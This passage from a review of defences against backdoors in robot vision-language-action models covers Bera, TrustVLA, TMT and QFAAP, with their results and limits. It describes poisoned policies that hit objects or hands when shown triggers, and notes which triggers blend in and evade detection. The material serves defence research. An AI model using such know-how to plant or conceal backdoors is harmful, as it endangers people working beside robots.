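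Bera also sorts the tokens of each later layer into six groups by the attention they receive and selects the group with the highest average attention. Six is the number of joints in the arm, though Li and colleagues don't explain why groups of image patches should correspond to joints. Bera treats a token as part of a trigger only if both its features and its attention are suspicious. It masks the patches for those tokens, and a second network fills them in from the surrounding image. The policy then acts on the rebuilt image.

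Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with two VLA models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA. The tasks were grasping a drink can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. The backdoor's trigger was a checkerboard that filled 10% of the view, and it made the robot do something dangerous, such as hit a teddy bear or the table. The poisoning rate was 30%.

The tests compared Bera with six existing methods. UNICORN and BTI-DBF(P) use trigger inversion. ZIP and SampDetox damage the whole image and rebuild it, much as *ODPure* does for detectors, while DeDe masks random parts. SparseVLM, which is not a defence, discards some tokens to save computation. The table gives averages over the four tasks for DexGraspVLA, with 30 trials per task. "Recovery" is the share of triggered trials in which the robot completed its proper task.

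| Method | Success without trigger | ASR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 93.3% | not reported |
| UNICORN | 76.7% | 67.5% | 8.3% |
| SampDetox | 73.3% | 65.8% | 12.5% |
| ZIP | 66.7% | 63.3% | 15.8% |
| BTI-DBF(P) | 79.2% | 53.3% | 18.3% |
| SparseVLM | 84.2% | 49.2% | 19.2% |
| DeDe | 80.8% | 39.2% | 34.2% |
| Bera | 85.8% | 8.3% | 74.2% |

On OpenVLA, Bera lowered the average ASR from 93.3% to 5.0%, while success without the trigger fell from 82.5% to 80.0%. The small drop in success could easily be chance, but the fall in ASR is far too large for that. Where ASR was 8.3% and recovery was 74.2%, the robot neither did the dangerous action nor completed its task in about one triggered trial in six. Such a failure is much better for somebody standing next to the robot than a successful attack.

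The comparison of tokens with clean ones contributes most to Bera's performance. Li and colleagues replaced each part of Bera in turn with a cruder substitute and scored each version by averaging its success rate without the trigger and the share of attacks it stopped. The full method scored 87.5%. Replacing the token comparison lowered the score to 57.5%, replacing the rebuilding network lowered it to 68.3%, and replacing the attention step lowered it to 78.8%.

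A checkerboard covering a tenth of the picture is a conspicuous trigger. Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the cap fitting well into a scene with everyday objects. An attacker would probably prefer the bottle cap for the same reason. The policies were also trained on far more poisoned data than most attacks need, although Li and colleagues report recovery above 80% at every poisoning rate they tried on the can-grasping task.

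### Monitoring the policy's internal features

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether the suspicious patch actually affects the policy. It measures how uncertainty varies across the image and through the policy's layers. In the backdoored models studied, a trigger makes the uncertainty nearly the same everywhere. If the pattern departs too far from that of clean runs, TrustVLA covers candidate patches and measures it again. It fills in a patch only if covering it brings the pattern back to normal. If no patch of up to 16 tokens (about 6% of the image) passes this test, the robot enters a fail-safe mode.

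In simulation, the triggers for BadVLA and INFUSE reduced OpenVLA's task success to zero. The TrustVLA defence increased it to between 84.0% and 97.6%, and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. Compressing the images or adding noise had no effect on either backdoor. Resetting a fifth of the model's weights hardly affected BadVLA and left INFUSE with an average attack success rate of 60.1%.

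Fu and colleagues also ran BadVLA on a real arm with a different model, $\pi_{0.5}$, and a purple block as the trigger.

| Task | Honest model | Backdoored, no trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting strawberries in a bowl | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Placing and stacking blocks | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The defence restored most of the backdoored model's success. On the strawberry task, however, the backdoored model had nine fewer successes in 30 runs than a clean model even without a trigger. The 15 successes with the defence are therefore close to the backdoored model's normal level but well below a clean model's. Three people worked on both Bera and TrustVLA, so the two results are not fully independent.

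A monitor trained on normal runs may also wrongly flag a new task as an attack. *TMT* tests this by training its detector on clean runs of three simulated tasks, then using it to monitor the policy on other tasks from the same set. The detector checks whether the tokens entering the model, and the way they change from layer to layer, resemble those in clean runs.

On the unfamiliar tasks, the detector caught 100% of triggered runs for BadVLA, 83.4% for GoBA and 73.6% for DropVLA. It raised false alarms in 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of clean runs. It matched or beat ten other methods, including TrustVLA. However, the detector needs a confirmed attack on a familiar task to choose which layers to monitor in its layer-to-layer check. An alarm may also come too late. DropVLA opens the gripper almost at once, and stopping the arm after that doesn't save the object it was holding.

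### Keeping the gripper away from a hand

Li's doctoral thesis proposes a different defence against the SEMBA attack on grasping. The Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy (QFAAP) leaves the backdoor in the model and is designed to stop the arm from gripping anything close to a person's hand.

QFAAP uses a side effect of grasp models, which tend to give an object a lower score when a region with a very high score lies within about a centimetre of it. QFAAP finds the hand in the camera image and covers it, in the image only, with a pattern that the grasp model scores very highly. This lowers the scores of objects beside the hand. The software then sets the hand's own score to zero, and the arm moves to the point with the highest remaining score.

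Suppose a trigger next to the hand scores 0.93 and a cup farther away scores 0.82. If the pattern on the hand lowers the trigger's score to 0.40, the arm takes the cup. Without the pattern, setting the hand's score to zero would leave the trigger at 0.93, and the arm would go to the trigger.

To create the pattern, Li uses a finished grasp model and a dataset of grasping images. Let $Q_p$ be the scores inside the pattern and $Q_o$ the scores in the rest of the image. Apart from a term that keeps the pattern smooth, the search minimises

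$$-\operatorname{E}(Q_p)+0.1\operatorname{Var}(Q_p)+0.5\,\big|\min Q_p-\max Q_o\big|,$$

averaged over the images. The first two terms make the scores inside the pattern high and even. The last term pushes the lowest score in the pattern towards the highest score outside it. During use, the software also makes a small adjustment to the pattern in every frame to suit the shape of the hand.

In the test with SEMBA triggers, a hand came within half a centimetre of a blue trigger, and a second object lay elsewhere on the table. Li ran 100 trials and counted how often the model chose a grip away from both the hand and the trigger.

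| Method | Grip chosen away from hand and trigger |
|---|---|
| Original grasp model | 12% |
| Hand's score set to zero | 13% |
| QFAAP | 90% |

The arm did not move in these trials. The thesis also doesn't mention that the grasp model was backdoored, and the results are almost the same as those with ordinary objects in place of the trigger (13%, 15% and 88%). The trials therefore show that QFAAP can draw an arm away from a bold blue square near a hand, but they don't establish that it can do so when the model has learned to score that square above everything else. They also didn't include a trigger worn on the hand, as in the original handover scenario.

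Li also measured how often the arm hit a hand in real grasping trials with ordinary objects. In moderately cluttered scenes, the arm hit the hand in 62% of 100 attempts with the original model, 58% with the hand's score set to zero, and 16% with QFAAP. These rates are high because someone deliberately moved a hand toward the object with the highest score. In denser clutter with more than one hand interfering, the arm hit a hand in 13.3% of 150 attempts with QFAAP. When QFAAP failed, the experimenters used the emergency stop.

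A simpler method is to widen the area around the hand in which the score is zero. With a margin of 10 pixels, the arm hit a hand in 50.7% of attempts in the denser scenes. When Li used 15 pixels and let the scores rise gradually with distance from the hand, the rate was 36.7%. Li rejects a wider margin because it would put too much of the table out of the robot's reach. But the trials didn't include one, so they don't show how much reach an owner would lose for the same protection.

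QFAAP's protection is strongest when the hand touches the object and weakens quickly with distance. The model's grip was safe in 93.3% of trials at contact, 81.0% at half a centimetre, 47.6% at one centimetre and 17.4% at two. An opening gripper can easily hit a hand two centimetres from the object, so a person could be in danger just outside the range where the method works.

The method did little harm to ordinary grasping, which succeeded 80.0% of the time with hands present and 81.3% without. It takes 0.08 seconds per image, fast enough for the arm to change course when a hand moves in. It alters only the colour image, whereas SEMBA's trigger can also include depth. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (2026) extends the approach to colour and depth together.

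### What the defender has to know

Removing a backdoor is most reliable when the defender can reproduce its trigger. *TMT* describes a repair that uses pairs of scenes, one with the trigger and one without. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy, $\pi$, chooses an action from the clean image $o$ and the instruction $u$. A second copy, $\pi_\psi$, learns to choose the same action from both the clean image and the triggered image $\tilde o$, by minimising

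$$\lVert\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2.$$

This raised task success with the trigger present to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and changed success without it by at most 2.2%. The defender doesn't need a policy without a backdoor for comparison, because the backdoored one works normally on clean images. But the defender must first find the trigger, perhaps by examining the scene where a run-time detector raised an alarm. Fine-tuning doesn't require the trigger, but it failed against the attack on the industrial arm and mostly failed against INFUSE.

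A defender who cleans the input must guess the kind of trigger correctly, but doesn't need to know what it looks like. The method of Zhang and colleagues assumes an object outside the task area, while Bera and TrustVLA assume a compact patch in the image. Bera and TrustVLA also need clean runs from the robot and access to the policy's tokens and attention, which a customer of an online service may not have. None of these methods would remove a trigger phrase from the instruction or help against *State Backdoor*, in which Guo and colleagues use the arm's starting pose as the trigger.

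A defender can use QFAAP without knowing anything about the trigger, but needs a grasp model's weights and a set of grasping images to compute QFAAP's pattern. The defender also has to know which harm to prevent and be able to recognise it in the image. Limits on force and speed require no information about the trigger either, since they apply whatever caused the motion, but the defender still has to know which harm to prevent. Neither a hand detector nor a force limit would stop an arm from putting a screw in the wrong container.
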